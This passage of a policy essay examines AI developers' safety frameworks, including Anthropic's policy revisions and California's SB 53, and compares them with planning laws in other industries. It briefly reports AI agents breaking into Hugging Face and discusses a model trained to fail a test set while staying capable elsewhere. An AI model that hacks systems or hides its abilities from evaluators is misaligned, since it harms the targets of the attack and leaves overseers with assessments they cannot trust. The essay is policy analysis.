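Anthropic also reduced its commitments shortly before the launch. On 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. That commitment would have required it to publish its ASL-4 tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals the weights. The earlier standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

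Anthropic justified the May change by arguing that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through someone bypassing its filters than through theft. This is a fair argument about biological weapons, but it was just as good a year earlier. Because Anthropic made it eight days before a deadline, it looks as if the company was fitting the standard to the security it had.

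### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which removed that language.

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does, so a pause by one might not help. It said that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

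It also said its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a trial finishes, the company has a more powerful model.

Some of the later safeguards might also have been impossible for a company to build alone. The highest level on RAND's security scale, meant to stop the most capable governments, is "currently not possible", according to the RAND report that Anthropic quotes. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

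The most detailed independent analysis is Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. It describes a problem that any regulator would also face. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause. A strict rule can therefore make a company's risk assessments less honest, at least when the company decides whether the rule applies.

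Williams and Freund compare three courses open to Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which it believed would mean falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used an escape clause whenever the pledge became inconvenient, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly and explain why, which is what it did and what they prefer. Their view of the change was rather negative at first and became more positive, but they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

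#### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, and the escape clause is central to the dispute. In 2023 the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help stop it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover cases where another developer was on track to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which made the pause conditional on what rivals did.

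Anthropic can reasonably claim that it never promised an unconditional pause. But it put the qualifying clause in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that the company failed to correct people who thought the pledge was binding. Someone who took a job there in early 2024 because of the policy has a stronger complaint than someone who read the footnote in 2025.

No evidence has emerged that Anthropic was training a model in February 2026 that its old policy would have forbidden. The promise to pause therefore seems to be one of the promises that were rewritten before they took effect.

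A less famous promise in the same policy was much closer to taking effect. Under version 2, if a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but warned that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Fourteen days later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, at which Anthropic merely recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" for safety.

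Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, and it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same issues. But in 2024 Anthropic had a public plan for what it would do when its models could replace junior researchers, and it changed that plan shortly before it would have become relevant.

#### What replaced it

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must explain how dangerous its models are, including some that it uses only internally, and whether their benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and an independent trust that oversees the company must both approve the report.

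Of all the documents AI companies publish, Anthropic's report is the most like a justification, but it covers only models that exist on a given date. A 47-day pre-training run could start and finish between two reports, and Anthropic would not have to mention the run until it had a model to assess.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, a system that found ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal on 6 October. The goal resembles a good preregistration because it had a date, a standard of comparison and a statement that Anthropic was only moderately confident of success, but Anthropic itself chose the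 goal, ran the comparison and declared the result.

### A threshold met in a share prospectus

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. On 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. It introduced this threshold in October 2024 and revised it in March 2025 and in February, April and July 2026. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a single model can meet the threshold by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

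Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a company normally triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the company would meet the threshold if it made that gain in a single year.

In August Anthropic reported that AI was accelerating its progress by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In the example above, progress at that rate would produce a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

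The July revision had narrowed the threshold so that it would not count as crossed if AI's contribution, however large, only offset a decline in other sources of progress. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. That explanation is probably sincere, but when a company redefines a limit while its own measurements are within a few percent of it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient.

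On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its IPO prospectus that it had met the threshold. It wrote that the determination was "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Two weeks earlier, the company had warned investors only that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. US law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may be why Anthropic disclosed this there first.

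Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, even though it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have reached it. In that one respect, Anthropic was stricter than the policy's critics might have expected. Removing the automatic pause may have made the declaration easier, as Williams and Freund's point about incentives would suggest.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical development work, and use AI to search those records for threats. It also plans to test its models' behavior systematically and publish the results with outside review. It doesn't have to stop or delay anything unless its terms on competitors apply.

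#### The terms on competitors

Anthropic commits to delaying development and release as needed in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model beyond the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

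In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their precautions, and wait until it does. Anthropic also makes a weaker promise to put significant effort into adopting a rival's better safeguard if it costs no more, but this doesn't necessarily involve a delay.

These terms don't cover a rival that is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the case Anthropic used to justify the new policy and probably the most likely one. The duty to match the others no longer applies if even one competitor is careless, and Anthropic avoids the duty that comes with a lead if any competitor is close behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead.

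### A delay that no policy required

Amodei made that remark while announcing that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. No security incident prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

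The most important case so far for justification before training is a leading developer's decision to hold back a large pre-training run because its security and safety work were not ready. The delay is nearly as long as the imagined model's entire run. But Amodei presented it as voluntary, and the company's policy had allowed a pause without requiring one, so the delay is weak evidence of whether frameworks bind the companies that write them.

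Anthropic's six-week pause weakens the argument for dropping the pledge. Nine months before it paused alone, the company had said that doing so would hurt a company too much. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news. They may have risen for other reasons, including rumors of a breakthrough in code-breaking, but investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster. Williams and Freund assume a pause with no end date in all three of their courses of action. Anthropic could have promised a limited pause instead, such as up to two months whenever its security falls short of a stated level.

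The company has made a new promise of roughly this kind. After training any model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also calls for compulsory risk assessments, which Nolan reports would extend to internal training runs.

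He also writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it believed that nobody could do so safely. This is broader than the old pledge, but he gives no threshold or test, so nobody could show that he had broken it. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of the company, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but not always, and a framework is supposed to remove that uncertainty.

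### Scores and missing reports

Other companies' frameworks are mostly less detailed than Anthropic's. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had specified a level of model ability at which they would pause development.

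These scores measure only documents, and a company could run careful tests that it doesn't describe. That doesn't excuse the missing pause thresholds, because nobody outside a company can tell whether it has moved a limit it kept private.

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring behavior in 2025, when they checked what sixteen companies had disclosed about eight promises the companies made to the White House in 2023, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the security of weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses, so some that scored zero may still protect their weights. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a company's precautions work, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face a year later.

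Twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by the end of 2025. The other eight were by then ten months past the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but didn't publish it until August. In July, it had released Grok 4, then its strongest model, without a safety report.

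Larger companies have been late too. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety document on 16 April, although it had promised the White House that it would report on the safety of significant new models when it released them. Google said the first version was experimental. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

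These are the clearest broken promises on record, and they concern documents with deadlines. They may be the clearest partly because outsiders can see when a document is missing but not when a company has skipped a test. In each case the company could also defend itself by choosing what counted as a release or a frontier model. A requirement to write a justification before each "training run" would allow the same defense unless the law defined the term.

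### Since SB 53 took effect

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check what companies claim.

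The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated it high-risk for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards at this level to prevent the model from acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026).

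OpenAI argued that these safeguards applied only to a model that could also work autonomously for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode replied that OpenAI was blaming the wording rather than admitting that it hadn't followed or updated its plan.

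OpenAI appears to have faced no penalty. The dispute shows how much depends on the wording when a company writes the rule it must obey. A court might well accept OpenAI's reading, and other developers have now seen that ambiguous wording can benefit them.

The maximum fine for one violation is also small, no more than the cost of renting the chips for the imagined model for a day. And a company that expects to miss a commitment can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore penalizes broken commitments, but Anthropic could have withdrawn its pause as easily under the law as it did without the law.

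SB 53 may not cover Anthropic's best-known promises, which are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary and wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. If a court accepted that division, Anthropic could depart from the voluntary policy without breaching its duty to follow the framework, though the law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Other companies could likewise promise less in the framework the law requires than in a voluntary public policy.

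California's strongest action so far relies on laws other than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, accusing the company of endangering the public. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accused it of stonewalling state investigations. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

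California alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing its models, after assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The suit therefore concerns conduct before release and treats the company's public assurances as part of the wrong. If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it trains and tests models, which would probably matter more than a fine. But companies would also learn that specific public assurances can be used as evidence against them, and promising less is the easiest way to avoid that.

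## Do firms in other industries change when they must write a plan?

For decades, laws have required factories, food processors and government agencies to write plans but left the contents largely to them. These plans have a longer record than AI companies' safety frameworks, and in a few cases researchers have compared firms that had to write one with similar firms that didn't.

Most safety rules either require equipment, such as a filter on a chimney, or limit a result, such as the amount of smoke that comes out. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) use that term for rules that instead make a firm study its own risks and plan how to reduce them. They think these rules work best when officials can't cheaply measure the harm, and when firms differ too much or change too fast for one technical rule to suit them all. Both conditions hold for advanced AI, but they also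 make it hard for officials to tell a good plan from a bad one.

### When a plan is enough

In the early 1980s, residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic waste for a cluster of childhood leukemia cases. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), the state seemed likely to ban many chemicals by the end of the decade, and industry negotiated a planning law to avoid a ban. Since 1989, the law has required firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to track them through the factory and plan how to use less. A state-authorized planner certifies each plan, but the public can't read it and the firm doesn't have to carry it out.

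Still, about 80% of the plants in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. Coglianese and Lazer explain why with a simple model. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's gain from carrying out the plan, which the firm learns only by planning. Without a planning requirement, a firm plans if the expected gain, E(M), is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive.

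Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves it $1 million, and otherwise finds nothing. Then the expected saving, E(M), is $100,000. If the study costs $150,000, the firm won't pay for it. But if the law requires the study and the firm finds the saving, it will make the change without further pressure.

Now add a 10% chance that the study uncovers a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator then makes the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected gain becomes

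E(M) = 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The firm would now prefer not to look even if looking were free. If it has to look, it has a reason to keep its findings out of the plan.

An AI developer would probably face both situations in the same document. It might find that removing some files from its training data costs almost nothing, and remove them. It would be less eager to write that its security needs a six-month upgrade. Coglianese and Lazer think most firms have too little incentive to plan properly or to carry out an expensive plan, so the government usually has to enforce both.

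Judging whether a plan is sound takes more expertise than inspectors may have. Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to identify where contamination could occur, set a limit at each point and record whether they keep to it. The Department of Agriculture has inspectors at every plant, but when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 of those had an incomplete analysis of hazards. The inspectors on site could see whether a plant followed its plan, but often didn't know enough about microbes to judge the plan. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

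### Did pollution plans reduce pollution?

Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the differences between states to measure the laws' effect on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, only some of which had to plan. Toxic releases were already falling in much of the country, so Bennear tested whether they fell further at the plants that had to plan.

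They did, and those plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes an earlier version of the work, which found that plants with the duty cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. The effect seems to have faded after about six years. That fits the model above, since a firm would find most of the changes that pay for themselves while writing its first plan and would have fewer left to find in later ones.

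A later study, *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* (Ramirez Harrington, 2013), was less encouraging. It looked at plants owned by S&P 500 companies between 1991 and 2001. Mandatory planning led the plants to adopt more pollution-prevention practices, especially if they had experience with such practices, but did not meaningfully reduce pollution. Numerical targets did reduce it, but only at plants that had already faced a lot of enforcement.

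The two studies used different plants and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Environmental staff at large companies may have found the cheap savings before any law required a plan. If so, the second study is the better guide to what would happen at a leading AI developer, which also has specialists and would think about its costs without a law.

Other state programs may also account for some of the improvement that Bennear attributes to planning. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programs cut annual releases by 11% to 15%. These programs offered technical help, seminars, grants and awards, or charged fees and penalties tied to reporting. Massachusetts gave firms technical help along with its planning law, so it is hard to say how much the plan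 contributed there. Bui and Kapon also found that knowledge spread between plants in the same industry, including across state lines. A comparison between states could therefore understate the effect of planning, because plants that didn't have to plan would copy some of what the others learned.

### Environmental impact statements

Coglianese and Nash compare these laws with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which has applied to US federal agencies since 1970. Before an agency builds a dam or permits a company to build a pipeline, it must study the effects if they are likely to be significant. It publishes a draft environmental impact statement, takes public comments, compares alternatives and then decides. It may still choose the most harmful option. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA prohibits "uninformed" decisions rather than "unwise" ones.

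A nuclear or drug regulator can refuse a permit because the evidence of safety is too weak, whereas an opponent under NEPA can only argue that the agency skipped a step or ignored something important.

Even so, the process has changed some large projects. In 1992 Energy Secretary James Watkins told a congressional committee "thank God for NEPA". He had been pressed to choose a technology for producing tritium, which is used in nuclear weapons, and the review gave him time to avoid what he came to think was the wrong choice. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor traced changes in Army Corps of Engineers and Forest Service projects to the environmental specialists the agencies had hired to write the statements. These specialists could warn an engineer that a project with a weak statement might lose in court.

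Agencies also change projects to avoid writing a full statement. If an agency can reduce a project's expected harm below the level that counts as significant, for example by moving a road away from a wetland, it can write a much shorter document. This probably improves many small projects, but agencies have often failed to check later whether the promised changes were made.

The forecasts in impact statements have been poor. In 1987 Paul Culhane and two colleagues published an audit of 239 forecasts from 29 statements. Most gave no precise figure, and fewer than a third clearly matched what happened. Few were plainly wrong, because vague forecasts, such as that water quality "may decline somewhat", are hard to contradict.

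#### Length, delay and lawsuits

The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5 years. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. Some of the delay had other causes, such as a lack of funds or a design change. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Appendices don't count towards the page limit, so an agency can meet it by moving text into an appendix.

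People who work on these statements often say that they write for a judge. The legal researchers John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in 2020 that opponents sue over only about one in 450 NEPA decisions, but most of those decisions concern minor matters that need little or no analysis. Lawsuits are much more common over large projects. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University examined 355 large energy and transport projects with full impact statements and found lawsuits over 28% of them, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. An agency planning a solar farm therefore has good reason to write a longer statement, in case it has to defend it in court.

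Lawsuits also gave the Act much of its force. At first the Atomic Energy Commission told its licensing boards that they could ignore environmental questions about a reactor unless an outsider raised them. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the boards had to consider these questions themselves. Without the threat of lawsuits, Taylor's specialists would have had much less influence over the engineers. That threat therefore seems to cause both the useful changes and many of the unnecessary pages, but nobody has measured how much of either.

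In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies about what an environmental impact statement should cover. If fear of lawsuits has been making statements long, they should now get shorter. But the new page limits should also shorten them, so it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

### How procedures come to count as compliance

Sociologists have a theory of how a planning law can fail without anyone openly breaking it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but said little about what they had to do to comply. Lauren Edelman found that personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies and complaint procedures, which other employers copied. After seeing the same procedures in case after case, judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer was fair. Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, meaning that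 the organizations a law is supposed to regulate end up deciding what it requires.

Edelman and four colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had complied with the law because it had a procedure, without asking whether the procedure worked. A defense that the Supreme Court established in 1998 encourages this inference. It lets an employer escape liability for some harassment by a supervisor if the employer took reasonable care to prevent harassment and the victim unreasonably failed to use its complaint system.

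Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely check all of an organization's work, so they check its system for controlling the work. The organization responds by producing records that are easy to audit. These records may have little to do with the work staff do, or staff may start doing whatever looks best in them.

Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to technology companies in *Industry Unbound* (2021). Waldman interviewed people who worked on privacy and found that much of their work had turned into forms and checklists, while engineers made the important design decisions with little input from them. Some of the organizations that wrote DPIAs after settling a product's design behaved the same way.

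Courts and regulators accept such procedures partly because they have little else to judge by. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, notes that prosecutors deciding on charges have to assess whether a company's compliance program is effective, although the company's own managers struggle to measure this. Courts and regulators could easily come to treat an AI developer's safety framework the same way. After an accident, a judge who can't evaluate the developer's tests may be impressed by its 60-page policy and safety committee.

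But written procedures sometimes change what firms do. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared employers' diversity programs with the people who became managers at 708 workplaces over three decades. Training did little. Women and Black employees made broader gains after employers appointed committees or staff responsible for results, or adopted affirmative action plans that made someone responsible for a numerical goal.

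### Telling paper from change

A firm can produce a thick file whether or not it changes how it operates, so reading the file won't show whether it changed. If plans work, firms that must write them should spend more on changes than similar firms that needn't, and outsiders should be able to measure the results. If firms comply only on paper, they will have better records but just as many accidents.

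According to Coglianese and Nash, a study of British industrial sites found that those with a formal environmental management system kept better records and trained more workers than similar sites without one, but had just as many accidents and enforcement actions. Most of these systems were voluntary, so the result applies only indirectly to plans required by law.

The state pollution plans partly pass the test. Bennear found a difference in releases as well as in procedures, but Ramirez Harrington found more prevention practices without a meaningful fall in pollution, as we would expect if plants complied only on paper. Both relied on figures that the plants themselves reported to the government. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. I think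 the plans produced a modest, temporary improvement at ordinary plants, mostly from changes that cost the firms little. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese (2012) similarly say that flexible rules in general "can sometimes work, to some degree".

There is a better measure for the meat plants, because the Department of Agriculture tested the meat itself. It found Salmonella 10% to 60% less often after the planning rule took effect, depending on the product, despite the defective plans. But the department introduced limits on Salmonella at the same time, so plants may have cleaned up because they expected the tests, regardless of what was in their plans.

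Researchers can't test NEPA's effect by comparing projects with and without the duty, because every major federal project has it. The next best evidence is a final decision that differs from what the agency wanted before the review. Watkins's decision and Taylor's cases are examples, but they were selected, and nobody knows how many agencies wrote 600 pages to justify a choice they had already made. Edelman's account also fits NEPA only in part. For decades judges examined the statements closely and rejected some of them, so agencies couldn't rely on just having one. They responded by writing more, which is closer to what Power described.

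A law on AI training runs would have the same problem of comparison. It would cover a handful of companies, probably all at once, and no two of their runs are alike. To find out whether writing a justification changed anything, an official would need the company's dated earlier plans to see whether it dropped a dataset, postponed the start or paid for better security after its staff began writing.

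## How could a requirement be made to bind, and at what cost?

A justification written before a training run constrains the developer only if someone else can detect departures from it and hold the developer accountable for them. Whether someone can do this depends on the details of the document and the rule, which are easier to judge in a specific example than in general.

### A filing for one run

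Take the planned model with a trillion weights, whose loss a scaling law can predict and whose hacking ability it can't. Pre-training would use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On 100,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed, the run would last 70 days. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour it would cost $250 million to $500 million, or $3.6 million to $7.2 million a day. Before the run starts, the company files this document:

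| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Writing and repairing software for businesses; reviewing our own code, with a person approving each change |
| Data | 50 trillion tokens from 200 listed sources, after we removed viral genomes and working attacks on software |
| Expected abilities | On day 40 the model will exploit 5 to 10 of 100 secret software flaws |
| Test dates | Days 20, 40 and 60, then after each stage of post-training, with three attempts per flaw and our best tools |
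| Stopping thresholds | We will pause at 20 flaws; if a score is above the forecast, we will repeat the test within a week |
| Security | Only 40 named employees can reach the complete weights; an outside team has tried to steal a dummy copy and failed |

The company would consider a finished model dangerous if it could exploit 40 of the flaws. It expects post-training and better tools to at most double the score, so it promises to pause at 20.

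### Three surprises

On day 40, the model exploits 17 flaws. On day 45, the company buys an archive of bug reports from a security firm. The archive would add 400 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, but it contains thousands of working attacks of the kind the company said it had removed. On day 55, a rival releases a model that exploits 45 flaws and has weak safeguards. The company's managers now want to cancel the day-60 test and raise the pause threshold to 35.

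| Event | Private record | Notice | Published commitment | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 17 | Repeat the test and add both scores to the file | Repeat the test and tell the regulator | Repeat the test and publish that the forecast was too low | Repeat the test and follow the conditions of the approval |
| New data | Amend the list before using the archive | Send the regulator the amended list | Publish the amended list and the reason | Train only on the approved data until the regulator agrees |
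| Rival's release | Record the new threshold and the reason | Report the change | Publish the change and the reason | Keep the test, and the threshold of 20, unless the regulator agrees to change them |

Only an approval rule lets someone refuse permission for a training run. With a private record, a notice or a published commitment, the company can do whatever its managers want as long as it follows the procedure for changing the filing.

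The filing needs more than a threshold. The day 40 score of 17 is below the threshold of 20, so without the promise to repeat the test, the company could train for another 20 days before checking again. Under an approval rule, the regulator should decide before the run which scores allow it to continue. If the company instead had to stop for two weeks while officials considered the result, its chips would cost $50 million to $100 million over that time, less whatever it saved by giving them other work.

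The new data is easier to handle because the company can keep training on its approved sources while it waits for an answer. It has to ask before adding the data, since undoing the change later would mean returning to an earlier copy of the weights.

The rival's release is the hardest case. If anyone can already use a model that exploits 45 flaws, a second model that exploits 35 adds less danger than it would have a week earlier. Anthropic relied on a similar argument when it withdrew its pledge to pause. A regulator could accept new evidence about the danger as a reason to move the threshold, but not the loss of customers to the rival. But managers who mainly care about customers will also argue that the danger has changed, and officials will have a few days to tell the difference.

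When the company releases the model, an official can compare the release report with the filing and its amendments. Belfield suggests asking at this point whether the company did what it said it would do. In this example, the official would look for a second score by day 47, the archive in the list of data, and a test on day 60.

### Ways around the rule

The company could avoid most of this by wording its filing vaguely, as some scientists do when they preregister a study. A reviewer who read the filing before the run could send back any entry that no result could contradict. California officials still have to settle how much detail to expect in the frameworks SB 53 requires, according to the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes the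 law for producing merely "disclosure of intentions".

Even under a precisely worded requirement, a company could train its model to fail on the 100 flaws in the test while leaving it good at attacking other software. To guard against this, the regulator could choose some of the flaws itself and keep them secret, if it has staff who can find suitable ones.

**Quiet amendment** is easiest when the record is private. On day 55, the managers could rewrite the filing and backdate it. To rule this out without revealing the contents, the company could give the regulator a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. If anyone later changed a word, the code would no longer match. A dishonest company might deposit codes for five different filings and later produce the most flattering one, so the rule should allow only one original per run.

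A registry is simpler, because the government keeps the dated copy. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases in which developers would record a model's size, compute, data, security and test results. Developers would register before release and review their entries twice a year. That schedule is too slow for a 70-day training run, which could start and finish between two reviews. A registry for training would need an entry before the run starts and another before each change takes effect, giving the reason for the change.

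The law should then penalize only unexplained departures, because companies would promise less if it also penalized those they had explained. Even this lenient rule needs a large fine. Legislators cut the maximum fine under SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a percentage of annual turnover. At 1%, a company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $500 million, as much as the higher estimate for the whole run. The weakness of excusing explained departures is that a company can always think of a reason. "Competitive conditions have changed" would explain almost any amendment, so someone has to judge whether the reasons are good enough.

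**Splitting a run** avoids the requirement if the threshold applies to each computation separately. The company could divide its 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP into four runs of 7.5 × 10²⁵, each starting from the weights the last one produced, and every run would stay below a threshold of 10²⁶. The obvious remedy is to add up all the compute that went into a set of weights. A recital of the EU's AI Act does this, counting pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards one total. McKernon and colleagues would similarly record retraining and post-training compute, and group related models into families.

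A cumulative count can apply the requirement to the wrong people, though. If a hospital slightly adjusted a downloaded model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that compute would count toward the hospital's total and it would have to file. The European Commission avoids this by generally treating a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. But a company could make a large model considerably more dangerous with a modest amount of further training and still be exempt.

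#### Post-training and distillation

A developer could also file a cautious plan for pre-training and **move the risky work into post-training**. The law could require an update before each large stage, but the amount of compute a stage uses is a poor guide to whether it matters. Charnock and colleagues consider other triggers for an outside review, such as a big increase in ability, access to new tools, or a change in how the developer monitors its models. They note that triggers are hard to define, that often only the developer can see that one has occurred, and that the developer may disagree with the evaluators about whether a review is necessary.

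In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Counting the compute used to generate those outputs sounds like a remedy, but it hardly changes the total. A model needs roughly two operations per weight to produce a token, so the trillion-weight model could write a trillion tokens with

2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training a model with 100 billion weights on that text would take another 6 × 10²³ operations. The total of 2.6 × 10²⁴ is less than 1% of the original run and below even the EU's threshold, but the small model might learn much of the large model's skill in a narrow subject such as hacking.

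A better rule would require the developer to file for any model it trains mainly on the outputs of a covered model. That would work within one company, because an inspector can read its records. It would do little about an outsider who collects the outputs through thousands of ordinary customer accounts. A rule based on measured ability would cover the outsider's model, but only once that model exists.

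#### Training abroad

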